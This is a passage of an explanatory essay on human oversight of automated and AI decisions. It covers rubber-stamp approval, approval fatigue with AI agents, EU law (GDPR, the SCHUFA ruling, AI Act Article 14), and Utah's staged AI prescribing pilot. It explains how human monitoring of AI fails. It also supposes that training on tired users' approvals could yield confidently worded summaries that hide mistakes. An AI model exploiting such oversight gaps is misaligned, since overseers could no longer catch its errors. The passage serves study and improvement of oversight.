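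Those figures are mainly of historical interest. The experts answered a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Elon and Pew invited thousands of people, counted whoever replied, and called the exercise "nonscientific", so a different group of experts might easily have reversed the result. Elon University also describes the 44 percent as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow such control, which mixes wishes with forecasts. The question was also about how companies would design their products, so a respondent could say no because apps are confusing and still expect parliaments to run their countries.

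Some optimistic respondents thought that businesses would protect people's control because customers would demand it. Many pessimists thought that people would give it up for convenience. The haulage example suggests that both could be right about different markets. The manager will keep her job where customers demand careful quotes, but not where they take the first quote.

### What can narrow programs show?

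Expert systems were too narrow to test the whole hypothesis. Someone who lost work to one could usually do something else, and no country relied on them for its economy, culture and government at once.

Expert systems also depended on the people whose knowledge they used, as XCON did on the specialists who kept its rules up to date. An AI system that learns from data may need specialists much less, and its owner would then have less reason to listen to them. XCON's editors seemed satisfied, but that is weak evidence about workers whose employer no longer needs them for anything.

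The older programs provide some evidence about how delegation spreads. The Dutch grants agency automated one step after another even though it had no rival competing for its students, so delegation can spread without the competition that drives the haulage firms. But physicians were free to ignore MYCIN and did, so even a capable program doesn't necessarily spread.

Whether society could correct a mistake is the hardest thing to judge from this record. Australians could end Robodebt because courts, journalists and lawyers who didn't rely on the scheme could challenge it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what would happen if those people had come to depend on similar systems themselves. No expert system spread widely enough to test this.

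## Which safeguards keep people in charge of decisions?

Courts and journalists usually step in after a system has done harm. To prevent harm, organisations and legislators mostly rely on requiring a person to approve what the machine proposes. The loan officer had the power to approve at nearly every stage of her bank's automation, but it preserved little of her influence. Approval can still work, but only under conditions that many employers don't provide.

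### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that would be fully automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the result. One of his examples is border police who search passengers that a program has picked out from booking records and social media. The officers can in theory ignore the program, but a border guard in the EU has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller. Police forces also use the searches to test whether the program works, so officers are expected to carry them out. Similarly, a driver in a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, by which time most emergencies are over.

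Wagner proposes seven criteria. An approval is more likely to be a rubber stamp if the person:

- has little time for each decision;
- lacks the qualifications to make it;
- carries much of the legal liability if it goes wrong;
- gets little support with demanding or distressing work;
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should suit the person;
- can't see all the relevant information;
- has no power to change the result, or hardly ever does so.

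The loan officer has the right qualifications, but she has too little time and can't see that the baker was in hospital.

The last criterion is hard to apply, because a careful person who oversees a good machine will also rarely disagree with it. Suppose the bank's agent gets one in 100 loan offers wrong, and the officer rejects one in 100. She may be catching every mistake, or rejecting good offers and missing all the bad ones.

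Mitchell and colleagues list a better test, which is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. If the bank planted 20 bad offers and the officer caught five, she would probably miss most of the real ones too. The planted offers might be easier or harder to spot than real mistakes, and the bank would have to withdraw them before they reached customers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate its staff.

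### Too much to approve

Someone overseeing an older program usually had to check one output, such as a risk score. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them. The person checking all this is usually also trying to get their own work done with the agent. After enough permission requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

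Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve confidently worded summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, and users would find even fewer mistakes. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their broader argument about lost skills as "oversight degrades the overseer". Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss of skill, and this position paper doesn't add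 a trial. The argument from fatigue is stronger because it doesn't depend on lost skill. An expert can stop paying attention within an afternoon, and a break may be enough to fix that.

Ben Green thought that rules requiring human oversight could do harm even when everyone followed them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because a government can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports their form of oversight. The public would then review this justification.

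Robodebt supports Green's argument. In its first year, staff calculated the debts by hand, so requiring a person to approve each debt would have changed nothing. A public review might have exposed the legal problem. The main objection is that good evidence about oversight is scarce, so a strict version of his test could block programs that are better than the offices they would replace. An agency could meet this objection by testing the program and the existing office on the same cases.

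### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law makes exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

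The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could add an employee who approves everything. Wagner quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities meant to close it. The guidance requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to be carried out by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives banks a score that estimates how likely a customer is to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might not have been able to get an explanation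 from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

The SCHUFA ruling is based on a score's actual influence rather than on who has formal authority, as critics of rubber-stamping wanted. It doesn't specify how much influence is enough. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If a loan officer overrules two of forty refusals, the score's influence is close to that level, but this is harder to say if the officer overrules fifteen.

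Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the act classifies as high-risk, including many that governments and companies use for hiring, credit and welfare. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

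Even then, the law may not ensure that overseers have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues note that such rules do little to address whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. A bank could train its loan officer to recognise automation bias and still expect her to process forty files in a morning.

### Asking for the person's view first

An employer can also change when people see a system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, ask to see the advice, or wait for it. These delays and extra steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced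 this mistake, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy demanding thinking.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording their findings first took no extra time. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more independent of the AI but less willing to reconsider.

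It may protect people less against an agent that argues, since the farming cooperative's analysts often gave in to their agent even after taking a position.

Obstacles like these also become harder to justify as a program gets more accurate. Suppose a person would otherwise accept all of a program's advice, and answering first lets her correct half of its mistakes. If the program is right in 70 of 100 cases, she corrects 15 mistakes, so answering first improves her accuracy as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than 15 of the 70 good answers, or about one in five. If the program is right in 90 cases, she corrects only five mistakes, so she must wrongly reject fewer than five of the 90 good answers, or one in 18, to improve her accuracy.

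This calculation doesn't apply when two answers are equally defensible, such as counting farms equally or weighting them by production. Analysts who form their own view first lose no accuracy in these cases, and the decision is more their own. An employer should therefore use the method mainly for choices that depend on values or judgment, and for programs that still make many mistakes.

A program can also present evidence without recommending an answer. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues gave people evidence for and against each possible answer. These people were more accurate and relied on the program less than those who got a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to go against the program when it would have helped them. In a study of 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation but had the program explain the difference between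 it and the choice the person would probably have made. Afterwards, these people made better decisions on their own than those who had received ordinary explanations, and they had been no less accurate while using the program. Both experiments used tasks with right answers, so they don't show how well these designs would work for the cooperative's analysts.

The earlier results with the blood-bank critic and with costly hints for puzzles also support making people think before they get help. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether, after a year, people would still think for themselves or would type in any answer just to see the machine's.

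### Saving attention for what matters

People can't carefully review every action an agent takes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act alone, checking simple properties automatically, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. In Anthropic's sample, about eight of every 1,000 actions were irreversible. If that rate holds elsewhere, a person could review those actions carefully and let the agent carry out the rest. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, and the bank might not think to include an email that contains the baker's accounts.

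Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* argues that designers should give up on autonomy as a goal. It recommends displays that let people see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. For an older person who needs help after dinner, for example, it recommends a small dishwasher beside the table rather than a robot that clears the table, because the person can load the dishwasher without help. But someone who can't lift a plate would probably gain more independence from the robot.

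The essay also proposes the equivalent of a flight recorder for AI systems. Such a log can't stop the actions it records, but people need it for what Kuflik called background oversight.

Reviewers also need to keep their skills, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. This has a cost that employers can estimate. In the earlier invented example, a doctor found adenomas in 28 of 100 patients alone and in 33 with AI. If she kept her skill by working alone with one patient in ten, her overall rate would be:

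0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 28 = 32.5

That is one fewer patient in every 200 with a detected adenoma. A hospital might avoid even this drop by letting the AI mark a suspicious spot only after the doctor has finished looking at that part of the bowel.

Advice to overseers and a better interface will do little if the employer rewards speed or, for example, pays bonuses based on the number of loans approved. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend removing targets that discourage careful checking, giving overseers breaks, and not choosing people who benefit when the output is approved.

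### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah is testing how far people can withdraw from a decision. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, for a fee that starts at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

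| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The system serves only adults, doesn't treat severe acne, and can choose only preapproved topical treatments. These restrictions strongly support the case for the pilot because they limit the harm a mistake can do even if no physician notices it.

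The first stage is justified if the physicians really check. Nolla says licensed clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be more convincing if the clinicians had written their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's. The nature of the disagreements also matters. Two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, but a dangerous prescription in one case out of 25 would be a good reason to stop.

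In the second stage, a physician can correct a mistake but no longer prevent it. This is reasonable only if a day's delay does little damage and serious mistakes are rare. The first 100 patients are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. Even if none of them received a harmful prescription, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, or about 15 harmful prescriptions among the next 500 patients. If all 600 patients in the first two stages were unharmed, the upper limit would fall to about 0.5 percent.

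The third stage depends on the size of the sample. Suppose one prescription in 100 is wrong and a physician checks 50 a week. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

After four weeks it is about 87 percent. A sample like this would reveal a common fault fairly soon but could miss a rare and serious one for months. To justify the third stage, the company would need a quick way for patients to report problems and a rule that brings back fuller review when the sample reveals a serious mistake or the software changes. The number of patients treated so far is a poor reason to reduce review unless the results were also good.

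The pilot handles responsibility better than many automated systems do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and forbids it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement lasts twelve months, so someone has to decide whether to continue the pilot, which provides useful background oversight.

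Utah may not be able to authorise all of this. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether an AI may prescribe at all. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) calls the state's program controversial and notes that its three newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. A physical therapy plan or a refill of another drug would need its own evidence, because a good record with acne creams shows little about either.

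### What companies and the Commission's advisers say

Few large companies mention the loss of human agency in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate, six acknowledged overreliance or unsafe use, and four acknowledged the loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 0.4 percent acknowledged the loss of human agency.

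These figures show what companies acknowledge, which may differ from what they do. A bank could give its loan officers plenty of time and never mention it in an annual report. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but seldom in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. The study also leaves out several developers of the most capable systems because they aren't listed on a stock exchange.

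Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and state what they are doing about each. They cite a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. After the rule took effect, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European ones. Agency is harder to measure than emissions. If companies had to report how many decisions a person approves, they could report a high number even if no one reviewed the decisions carefully. The share of planted errors that overseers catch would be more informative.

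On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, published a joint statement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses of AI advance faster, while requiring stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The reasoning is similar to that behind Utah's stages. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, and to learn from near misses as well as failures. They call for effective enforcement of the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the act's rules on human oversight by more than a year.

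DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency such a statement would protect. It gives the hypothetical example of a housing office clerk who oversees a program that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, the same as the border guards. With more time she could examine the ranking properly, but she still couldn't see what it had left out, and the applicants, who might know, have no way to tell her.
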